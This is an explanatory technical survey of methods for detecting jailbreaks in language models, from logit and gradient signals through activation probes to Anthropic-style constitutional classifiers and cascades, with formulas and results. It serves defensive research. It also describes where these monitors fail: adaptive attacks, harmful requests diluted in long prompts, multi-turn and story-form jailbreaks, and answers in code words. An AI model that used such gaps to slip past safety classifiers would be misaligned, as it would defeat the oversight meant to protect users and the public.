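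FJD can work through any interface that returns token probabilities. On GPT-3.5, Chen and colleagues got AUCs of about 0.95 against attacks developed on other models. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, by Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), also uses the logits from a single pass to predict whether the answer will be harmful. They report that their method stays effective on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without complete access to the logits. An attacker with full access to the model and the detector is much harder to stop. When Chen and colleagues optimised an attack against FJD on Vicuna 7B, the AUC fell to 0.48.

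### Earlier signals from gradients

Two methods from 2024 use gradients, which measure how strongly a result responds to small changes. Both need more computation than checking the first token, and one also needs access to the model's weights.

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with the answer "Sure" and computes how training on that pair would change the model's weights. Harmful prompts produce similar changes in certain parts of the model. GradSafe stores the average change from two harmful reference prompts, uses two harmless ones to find the parts of the model where harmful and harmless prompts differ most clearly, and flags any new prompt whose changes are similar enough to the stored average.

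On Llama 2 7B, it caught 95% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe, was 86%, which works out to a false positive rate of about 13%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that includes some jailbreaks, it caught 67% with a precision of 75%.

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) samples several answers to the same prompt and blocks the prompt if more than half are refusals. Otherwise, it makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, samples again, and estimates the gradient, which measures how sharply the refusal rate changes. The refusal rate tends to change more when the prompt is a jailbreak, so the system also blocks prompts with a large estimated gradient. The builder chooses an acceptable false positive rate, such as 5%, and sets the gradient threshold to meet it on a collection of harmless prompts.

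On Vicuna 7B, Gradient Cuff cut the average success rate of six attacks from 76.7% to 25.7%. It requires N × (P + 1) answers for each prompt, where N is the number of samples and P is the number of random changes. Hu and colleagues found that running ten times as many queries in parallel took only 1.3 times as long, but the extra queries still use hardware that could serve other users.

### SelfGrader

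Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask the model directly how dangerous the prompt is, but use the probabilities of the possible grades instead of the grade it would write. The grading prompt lists types of harm and gives scored examples, such as 0 for a question about baking a cake and 9 for one about blackmailing a colleague. It ends just before the grade for the user's prompt. The system takes the logits of the number tokens at that point, ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and applies a softmax to get a probability for each grade. The score is the average grade, weighted by these probabilities:

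s = Σᵥ v × p(v)

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 9, and the model assigns a probability of 40% to grade 2, 35% to grade 8 and 25% to grade 9. If it wrote down only the most probable grade, the verdict would be 2 and the prompt would pass, even though 60% of the probability is on high grades. The weighted average includes those grades and comes to 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.25 × 9 = 5.85, above the midpoint of 4.5.

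SelfGrader then has the model rate how safe the prompt is, reverses that score and averages it with the first. If the safety score in this example were 3.5, the combined score would be ½ × 5.85 + ½ × (9 − 3.5), or about 5.7, and the system would block the prompt. The standard version uses a scale from 0 to 100 if the model's vocabulary has a token for each number. It also drops the least probable grades before averaging.

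Written verdicts from a weak model can be very poor. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama 2 to label XSTest prompts as "safe" or "unsafe", it flagged 99% of the unsafe prompts but also, judging by its 51% precision, about three quarters of the harmless ones. A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I am 90% sure this prompt is harmful". SafeBehavior, a defence that has the model examine its answer, uses a stated score like this. The model generates that number as text, so it may not match the model's internal probabilities. SelfGrader calculates its score from those probabilities, so the same prompt gets the same score each time, and the builder can adjust the threshold in small steps.

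Zhang and colleagues compared SelfGrader with older signals on Llama 3 8B, using six types of attack and four sets of harmless prompts. The percentages are averages over these attack types and prompt sets.

| Method | Attack prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 6.3% | 0.2% | 0.20 s |
| GradSafe | 37.2% | 0.9% | 3.23 s |
| Gradient Cuff | 92.3% | 25.2% | 39.76 s |
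| SelfGrader | 97.5% | 1.9% | 0.77 s |

SelfGrader is clearly the best of the four, reducing the share of attacks that succeeded from 9.98% without a defence to 0.11%. The check nearly doubled the average response time, which was 0.86 seconds for the undefended model. On Qwen2.5 7B, the check took 1.33 seconds and the undefended model 5.29, so the relative delay was much smaller. Zhang and colleagues didn't test FJD, and its AUCs aren't comparable with these percentages.

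On Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, SelfGrader flagged every attack prompt and no harmless prompts, with more than 2,000 of each. Perfect results are rare in this field, so these should be tested independently. On Vicuna 13B, where SelfGrader could only use the numbers 0 to 9, it reduced the average attack success rate from 54.9% to 7.5%, but let through 55% of the jailbreak prompts that people had written and shared online.

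Much of SelfGrader's performance comes from the grading prompt. Without the scored examples, it let through 70% of attack prompts on Llama 3 instead of 2.5%. With a two-point scale instead of a finer one, it let through 11%. Without the question about safety, it flagged 29% of harmless prompts on average, including 77% of the programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not test the same prompt with the model writing out its grade, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from using the probabilities. They also prove a bound on the error of the score, but the bound includes the model's own grading error, so it can't guarantee that a weak model will grade well.

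Unlike FJD, this method lets the builder define what counts as harmful. When Zhang and colleagues added examples that treated medical questions as forbidden, the share of questions blocked in one medical test set rose from 0.4% to 94.3%, while false positives on ordinary instructions barely changed. The grading model can also be separate from the model that answers, so a company that rents its main model and cannot see the probabilities can still use the method.

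### Does low confidence mean an attack?

The tests of FJD don't show whether it responds to harm. The harmless prompts came from general conversations, reasoning problems and language tests. One example in the paper is a short request to explain a theory of group development, while its example of an AutoDAN prompt is several hundred words of elaborate role-play. A detector could separate the two kinds of prompt by length or style alone.

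Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, ran a more demanding test on a related signal, entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. Nikolenko and colleagues computed it at each token of the prompt, using predictions from the middle layers of three models. The average entropy did not reliably distinguish harmful requests from ordinary chat prompts, with an AUC of 0.89 on Qwen3 8B but only 0.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.62 on Gemma 7B.

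The trend in entropy from one token to the next worked better. A simple count of how often entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts had an average AUC, over six pairs of data sets, of 0.94 on Llama and Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma. But that direction was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma, so the researchers had to find it separately for each model.

Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. The AUC dropped to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma, worse than chance. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is constructed, not whether it is harmful. The Llama and Gemma versions they used had no safety training, so leftover refusals can't have produced the trend in those models.

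This is indirect evidence against FJD, because the harmful prompts contained no jailbreak and the entropy was computed from the prompt instead of the answer. Still, it shows that a confidence signal can separate harmful prompts very well from ordinary chat but fail completely on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

GradSafe's signal, however, depends on safety training, so it can't just be a reaction to odd text. Its score on XSTest, where 1 is perfect and guessing would get about 0.44, fell from 0.94 on the normal Llama 2 chat model to 0.57 on the version without safety training. Chen and colleagues' results fit this. Without the added instruction, first-token confidence had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.98 on the Llama 2 models across their four main types of attack, but 0.05 to 0.80 on Vicuna and Guanaco. Llama 2 often refused even harmless questions, so a jailbreak had more resistance to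 overcome. Safety training and odd text probably both contribute to the signal, in proportions that depend on the model.

SelfGrader is better at recognizing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, presumably because its prompt includes an explicit question about harm. On OR-Bench, it flagged 6.3% of harmless prompts with Llama 3 and 1.6% with Vicuna. It did worse on attack prompts in Bengali, missing 12% with Llama 3 and 37% with Vicuna. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested harmless role-play or harmless prompts in other languages, so the false positive rates for novelists and translators are unknown.

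A builder can easily check this by putting harmless questions into known jailbreak templates and into ordinary stories, translations and long documents. If the detector flags the templates regardless of the question, it is responding to the template. That may still be useful, since few people put harmless questions in jailbreak templates. If it also flags the stories and translations, it will annoy many legitimate users.

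### Transfer to other models

FJD still works fairly well against attacks that transfer between models. On Llama 3 8B, it had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94 against prompts developed on Vicuna, Llama 2 or Guanaco. Moving a detector to a new model is riskier. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gradient Cuff flagged 92% of attack prompts on Llama 3, 50% on Qwen2.5 and none on Qwen3.5. It took more than a minute per prompt on both Qwen models.

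Gradient Cuff recognises refusals by stock phrases, and a likely reason it failed on Qwen3.5 is that the newer model declines in other words or gives a safe partial answer. Unsafe behaviour doesn't explain the failure, since Qwen3.5 gave harmful answers to only about 0.1% of the attacks. First-token confidence may have a similar problem with models that write a chain of thought before they answer. Their first token usually opens the reasoning, and the decision to refuse may come before the visible answer. Chen and colleagues tested FJD on older chat models, so their results don't show whether it would work on models that reason first.

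## Detecting a jailbreak from the model's internal activations

Developers train a linear probe on labelled examples to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activations, which the model computes before its next-token probabilities. These activations can still indicate that a request is harmful after a jailbreak has weakened the refusal signal.

### The formula

A linear probe gives each token t a score z and turns it into a probability p:

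zₜ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

The a's are the model's activations at that token. The probe learns the w's and b in training, while the model's own weights stay fixed. For example, with two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b = −1, the score would be 1.5 and the probability of harm 82%. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4 joins the activations from every layer into one list and has a weight for each activation.

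The probe scores one token at a time, but each score depends on context because the activations at a token reflect all the text before it. The probe can use a function as simple as a weighted sum because models often represent concepts, including refusal, as directions in their activations.

### Training a probe for streamed answers

A service that streams its answers needs a prediction at every token, but the training labels usually cover whole exchanges. Suppose two answers to the same prompt begin with the same harmless paragraph on the history of chemistry. One goes on to give dangerous instructions, so its whole exchange is labelled "harmful". The other stays harmless and is labelled "harmless". If p is the probe's estimated probability of harm, the usual training loss at each token is −ln p for the "harmful" label and −ln(1 − p) for the "harmless" one. The activations in the shared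 paragraph are identical, so the probe has to give the same p in both exchanges. The sum of the two losses is lowest at p = ½, so the probe learns to rate the harmless paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They replaced each token's score with the average over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

They also weighted each token's loss by how harmful the probe currently finds it:

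loss = Σₜ gₜ × lossₜ, where gₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The weights g are a softmax over the tokens of the exchange. A very high temperature τ would weight all tokens almost equally, and a very low one would put almost all the weight on the highest-scoring token. The paper uses τ = 1.

Averaging can prevent a single high-scoring token from stopping a harmless answer. In an invented example with a window of 4 tokens instead of 16, the token "killer" in a harmless answer about killer whales scores 5 and every other token scores −4. Without averaging, the probe would rate the answer as 99% likely to be harmful at "killer". The average of that score and three scores of −4 is −1.75, which gives 15%, so the answer continues.

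A harmful answer might start with four harmless tokens that score −4 each, followed by four harmful tokens that score 3, 5, 4 and 4. The first full window ends at token 4.

| Token | Score | Average of last four | Loss at this token | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (harmless) | −4 | −4 | 4.02 | 0.03% |
| 5 (harmful) | 3 | −2.25 | 2.35 | 0.2% |
| 6 (harmful) | 5 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.6% |
| 7 (harmful) | 4 | 2 | 0.13 | 11.7% |
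| 8 (harmful) | 4 | 4 | 0.02 | 86.5% |

With equal weights, the average loss would be 1.44, and more than half of it would come from token 4, which the probe correctly scored as harmless. Training would push that score up. The softmax weighting reduces the loss to 0.05 and gives token 4 almost no weight, so the probe can keep scoring the harmless opening as harmless. The table also shows that averaging the scores delays detection. At a threshold of 50%, the probe flags this answer at token 7, while the raw scores would have flagged it at token 5.

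In harmless exchanges, the same weighting trains the probe to avoid false flags by penalizing isolated high scores more heavily. If four averaged scores are −4 and one is wrongly 2, the equally weighted loss is 0.44 and the softmax-weighted loss is 2.11, because nearly all the weight falls on the mistake. This suits streaming, where one false flag is enough to cut off the rest of a good answer.

Once the probe is running, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token window with an exponential moving average. It mixes each new score with the previous average, so the system needs to store only one number between tokens. *TrajGuard* (2026) gives some independent support for both kinds of averaging, since it reports that jailbreaks cause a sustained drift in the activations while the model is answering, not just isolated spikes.

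Another solution is to make the labels more precise. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI trained for its Beam model. A language model divided each recorded conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and judged each chunk separately by answering a fixed set of policy questions. A refusal that follows a harmful request therefore counts as harmless, which a single label for the whole conversation can't express. Chunks with uncertain verdicts got no label and served only as context. The probe is nonlinear and keeps a running summary of the conversation, which it updates at each token. It uses a variant of the same softmax-weighted loss within each chunk.

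On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, against 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. The researchers set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. Both the training and the test labels came from the same kind of automated judge, which probably favours the probe, since only the probe could learn that judge's labelling patterns during training.

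### Results on recorded attacks

Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, setting each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The probe reduced the attack success rate to about 1.4% when it used activations from all layers, and did consistently worse with fewer layers. It did better than a very small fine-tuned classifier and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model.

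The probe performed best with both changes to the training, worse with only one, and worst with neither. It also performed worse with windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens. Using more than about a quarter of the available training data did not improve it.

The 1.4% is probably a little too low, because an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer, even after harmful text had already come out. Cunningham and colleagues also cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about very long conversations. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did, although they all had the same refusal rate on ordinary chat. This difference would matter much more for a biology or chemistry service than for a general chatbot.

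### Combining a probe with a classifier

A builder who can afford a classifier as well may still want the probe. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of detectors by averaging their scores:

z_combined = α × z₁ + (1 − α) × z₂

The probe combined with the Haiku-based classifier let through far fewer attacks than either alone. Combining the Haiku-based classifier with the very small one helped only modestly, although this pair takes more compute to run. The weighting α was chosen using the test attacks, which slightly inflates the results, but weighting the probe and the Haiku-based classifier equally worked almost as well.

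The explanation is that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. If two scores have errors of the same size, with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two scores with equal variance removes only 5% of that variance if their correlation is 0.9, but 25% if it is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku-based classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two classifiers did. A low correlation could just mean that the probe is noisy, but then adding it would not have helped so much. The difference is plausible, since both classifiers learn from text alone while the probe uses what the protected model has computed about that text.

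McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues got a similar result in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) on the broader task of recognising conversations where the model's answer could have serious consequences. In the cases where a probe was least certain, they averaged its score with a language model's score. This combination performed better than the probe alone, even when the language model alone performed worse than the probe. It performed almost as well as Llama 3.3 70B, the best language model they tested, and used much less computation.

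When both detectors run in Anthropic's finished system, the probe has a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes internal activations as much harder to manipulate than a model's answers. Attackers can still evade probes, however, and McKenzie and colleagues advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions.

### What a probe costs

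Cunningham and colleagues estimate the cost for an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Each of the probe's weights needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so the total is

2 × number of layers × activations per layer

By one estimate, detecting a jailbreak from a model's internal activations takes about 377,000 operations per token, assuming 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A small separate classifier built on Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly two for each of its 4 billion parameters.

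The figures for the larger model are wrong. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 1,416 million embedding parameters, the numbers that represent the vocabulary, for about 262,000 tokens. That is about 5,400 numbers per token, which is also the number of activations per layer. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), a post on Google's developer blog, includes a printout of the model's structure that shows 62 layers with exactly 5,376 activations each. The 4,096 in the printout is the size of a component inside each layer. The correct estimate is 2 × 62 × 5,376, or about 667,000 operations.

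The estimate for the classifier is sound, since Google DeepMind counts 3.9 billion parameters in the language part of the 4B model. The classifier therefore uses about 12,000 times as much compute as the probe, not 21,000 times. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion still holds, because the probe adds only about a thousandth of one percent to the 54 billion operations that the 27B model needs for each token.

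Counting operations leaves out moving the activations to wherever the probe runs. Alfano and colleagues measured this in a working system with 64 simultaneous users. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters, similar to the linear probe in the Gemma estimate, and it reduced the model's output by 0.6% when it ran on an extra graphics processor. A probe mainly requires engineering work, that extra hardware and labelled data. The builder also has to train a new probe for every new model, because a probe's weights only work with the activations of one model.

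### Long prompts and other new kinds of input

Probes can lose much of their accuracy on inputs unlike their training data. The most thorough test is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on several kinds of prompt. The simplest probe was a linear one that averaged its scores over the whole prompt.

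Averaging token scores over the whole prompt can miss a short harmful request in a long prompt. If a harmful request of 200 tokens scores 5 per token and sits among 99,800 harmless tokens that score −4, the average is −3.98, almost the same as the −4 it would be without the request. Using the highest token score instead can cause false alarms on long harmless prompts. If each token of a harmless prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of at least one.

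An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, which gives a list of numbers yₜ for each token, and then computes

score = Σₜ exp(q·yₜ) × (v·yₜ) / Σₜ exp(q·yₜ)

The learned vector v measures how harmful a token looks, and q determines how much that token counts in the average. Averaging over a long prompt still dilutes the signal, so Kramár and colleagues computed the weighted average separately within every run of ten consecutive tokens and took the highest result. This is the "rolling attention" probe in the table. The last column shows the results for a language model given a detection prompt.

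| | Linear, averaged over prompt | Linear, highest moving average | Attention | Rolling attention | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
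| New jailbreaks in story form | 47.6% | 14.2% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security questions, short | 11.4% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security questions, several turns | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The rolling attention probe handled long prompts well although it was trained only on short ones. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave about the same overall error but cost 22 times as much. But no probe was good at everything. The rolling attention probe missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and more than 40% of the new jailbreaks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written by working the request into a story.

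The poor result in the second column may not apply to Anthropic's design, even though that design also uses a moving average and reacts to its peaks. Kramár and colleagues trained their probe on whole-prompt averages and only switched to peaks afterwards, so nothing in its training kept the peaks low in harmless text. Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss trains the probe to keep them low. The two probes also cover different subjects, and harmless security work looks a lot like an attack.

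Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds to suit a public service, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By that measure, using a probe and passing only its uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash on every case, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini. The study covered only prompts, so it doesn't show how well these designs would catch an answer that turns harmful halfway through.

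Which token positions a probe reads also matters. The detectors in *Before the Last Token* (2026) read only the activations at the prompt's final token. They caught at least 96% of the plain harmful requests in two standard collections. They also did well on a third collection, but missed a substantial share of the same requests once the researchers wrapped them in jailbreak templates. A probe trained only on plain requests may therefore fail to detect jailbreak prompts.

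McKenzie and colleagues' probe did better on new data. They trained it on synthetic examples from GPT-4o and tested it on six other collections, including medical notes and real conversations, where its average AUC was above 0.91. But at a 1% false positive rate, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. AUC can be high despite this because it also includes performance at false positive rates that no public service would accept. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it noticeably, so a builder should collect some before launch.

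### Harmless requests on dangerous subjects

The probes sometimes misclassify a prompt because of its subject rather than what it requests. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classed a question about picking up a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes. When they removed the word "emergency", the probe no longer classed the question as high-stakes.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) measured this with 450 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair have the same subject and similar wording, but one is harmful and the other is legitimate. For example, one might ask for help adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other for help analysing the program after an attack. Schwarz trained linear probes on five open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions for each model.

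The probes had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on broad test data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. With the thresholds unchanged, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of 70 on the Llama model. The same probes rarely flagged the harmless prompts in XSTest, so a good XSTest score does not rule out a high false positive rate on other prompts.

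Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. The probes usually scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner, but a harmless request about malware could still score higher than a harmful one about fraud. Even with thresholds chosen on other matched pairs, the two error rates averaged 23% to 33%.

The activations do contain the missing information, since probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction on all three models tested. Simple classifiers that only counted words and letter sequences also got worse on the pairs, so the probes' drop in performance is at least partly due to the training data and not to something peculiar to activations. If the harmful training examples are all about weapons and the harmless ones are all about cooking, a probe can separate them perfectly just by recognizing the subject.

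These probes were much cruder than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's, and their flag rates would not apply to those systems. But the same weakness could explain why Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless science questions. The practical remedy is to train the probe on many legitimate requests about the dangerous subject, but no probe can determine from the text alone whether a user has permission to test a company's network.

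### Following a prompt through the layers

A linear probe on all layers combines their activations in one sum. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) looks instead at how the model's representation of a prompt changes from layer to layer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, observed that a jailbreak prompt often resembles harmful requests in some layers and harmless ones in others. Plain requests of either kind are usually more consistent. The method works as follows:

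1. Run 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts through the model and store the activations at the last token in every layer.
2. Do the same for the new prompt, and in each layer rank all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from it.
3. Record the average rank of the ten nearest harmless references. If the ten nearest prompts overall are all harmless, this is 5.5, the lowest possible value.
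4. Compare the resulting list of ranks, one per layer, with the lists for harmless prompts, and flag the new prompt if its list is unusual enough.

A harmless prompt might have ranks of 6, 7, 6 and 6 in four layers, while a jailbreak might have ranks of 8, 90, 140 and 20. The last step uses an isolation forest, a standard method that repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual items end up alone after fewer splits. The forest is trained only on harmless prompts, so the builder needs no examples of jailbreaks. This is the method's main attraction, since a probe trained on known attacks may learn their style.

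Across ten attacks and four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, MTK had an average AUC of 0.94. The best of the seven other detectors, which uses a separate GPT model to judge the prompt, averaged about 0.85. In a test on Llama 2 7B with 5% false positives on ordinary prompts, MTK caught 95% of attacks and flagged 2% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts. A classifier that reads only the model's last layer caught 38% of attacks and flagged 32% of the OR-Bench prompts.

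The 2% is partly due to the choice of reference prompts, because 200 of the 800 harmless ones also came from OR-Bench. Adding such prompts to the other detectors' training data usually reduced their false positives, but most of those detectors then caught fewer attacks. With other collections of reference prompts, MTK's average AUC on Llama 2 fell to 0.88. A false positive rate of 5% on ordinary prompts is 50 times the refusal rate at which Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe, so MTK would need a much stricter threshold or a second check before a public service could use it. MTK also checks only the prompt, so it can't stop an answer that becomes harmful later.

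## Building classifiers that read the prompt and the answer

Unlike a probe, a separate classifier works from text, so a company can keep it when the main model changes. The best-documented method for building one is Anthropic's, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham and colleagues built the successor to that system.

### From written rules to training data

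The method starts with a constitution, here a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should block and allow. The published example covers chemical weapons. Its harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and its harmless ones include school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. Phishing and forging money also count as harmless, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons content, and the model's refusal training is meant to handle other crimes.

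The rules then guide the production of training data:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse, writes prompts for every category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to these prompts, and another model removes any refusals.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them, changing the system prompt or adding known jailbreak techniques. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
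4. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones.
5. The builders add ordinary harmless prompts and answers. Anthropic got these from contractors and did not use its customers' conversations.
6. The builders fine-tune one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers.

Sharma and colleagues used step 4 for their first system but left it out of the second. The supposedly harmless examples this step produced were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisy.

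The harmless rules improve attack detection as well as reducing over-refusal. Adding the data generated from them improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the classifiers already had the ordinary harmless text from step 5. This happens because the builder has to keep false positives below some limit. Suppose a classifier gives high scores to all chemistry, including 0.8 to homework questions. The threshold then has to be above 0.8, and an attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the homework score to 0.1, the builder can set the threshold at 0.5 and catch the attack.

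Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation all helped. Starting from a model that had only learned to continue text also worked better than starting from a finished assistant, probably because the assistant already treated a broader range of content as harmful. The resulting classifiers, built on the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, cost less to run and were more robust than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to do the same task, even when that prompt contained 32 examples.

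### Stopping an answer partway

The input classifier inserts the user's text into a template that describes the task and ends with "The dialog was". It computes a score from the model's probabilities for the next token, much as SelfGrader does, except that Anthropic has trained the model's weights for this task. The classifier also learns to block any prompt that tries to set up a code or cipher, whatever the subject, because the output classifier might not understand an answer in code. A user who sets up a cipher for fun could therefore get a refusal.

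The output classifier gives a score z at every token and predicts from it whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the prediction passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. In training, the prediction at token t is

pₜ = (1 − ω) × σ(zₜ) + ω × max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

σ turns a score into a probability with the same formula as in the linear probe. At first ω is 0, so each token's prediction depends only on its own score. ω rises to 1 by three quarters of the way through training, and the prediction is then the highest probability so far. If the tokens' individual probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the predictions become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the service works, since a low score at the third token can't restart an answer stopped at the second. Using the maximum from the start would make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would get corrected.

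A classifier can flag a harmful answer after some of the harmful text has already been generated. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases (1.17% of attempts) the text before the cut was already harmful. The software around the classifier can also fail. During tests with outside attackers, a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One attacker's report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to this bug.

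### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer can both miss harm that becomes clear only when the two are read together. Cunningham and colleagues found two general kinds of attack that exploited this. In one, the attacker scatters a request through a long, harmless-looking text, and the request often becomes recognisable only when the model starts to answer. In the other, the attacker gets the model to answer in code words.

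Such tricks also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. The large gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, so it can catch some attacks that separate input and output classifiers miss. Anthropic did not have to train one specially, because its input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. The exchange classifier more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but it used about 50% more compute than the separate classifiers because a model the size of Haiku, rather than a smaller one, had to read the answers.

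### The cascade

Very few exchanges have anything to do with weapons, so running the best classifier on all of them wastes compute. A cascade screens every exchange with a detector that uses little compute, then passes only the suspicious ones to a better detector. The first detector can have many false positives because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the screening model cost about a third as much as the second classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is

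1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The screening model accounts for 77% of this, so a cheaper one would save the most. The final system uses a linear probe instead, which costs almost nothing. Of 1,000,000 exchanges:

- the probe scores all 1,000,000 and lets about 945,000 continue without another check
- it escalates about 55,000 to the classifier
- the system refuses about 500 and lets the other 54,500 continue.

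If the system refused everything the probe flagged, it would refuse 110 times as often. The final score for escalated exchanges is the weighted average mentioned earlier, 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose the system refuses any exchange with a total score above 0, and the probe gives each of two exchanges a score of 2. If the classifier scores the first −4, the total is −0.7 and the answer continues. If it scores the second −1, the total is 0.65 and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have allowed it.

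The main weakness of a cascade is that the classifier never checks attacks that the probe fails to escalate. If the probe misses 2% of attacks, the cascade misses at least 2%, even with a perfect classifier. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low, even though this sends tens of thousands of harmless exchanges to the classifier.

### Compute and refusals

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, with the compute of the last-generation one set at 100:

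| System | Design | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier, built on Claude Haiku 3.5 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Small classifier, then one built on Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | Linear probe, then the probe and a Haiku 4.5 classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

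The cascade accounts for only part of the drop in compute from 150 to 27.8. The updated second-stage classifier would have cut compute to a third, or about 50, even if it had run on all traffic. Running such a classifier on 5.5% of traffic should take about 2.75, so the final figure of 3.5 is plausible.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that their classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the last-generation system in the table cost about the same, the final one adds around 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4 traffic. These percentages would be different for a service with short prompts and long answers. In the 2025 estimate, the average conversation had about 19,300 input tokens and only 607 output tokens, so nearly all the classifiers' work was reading prompts.

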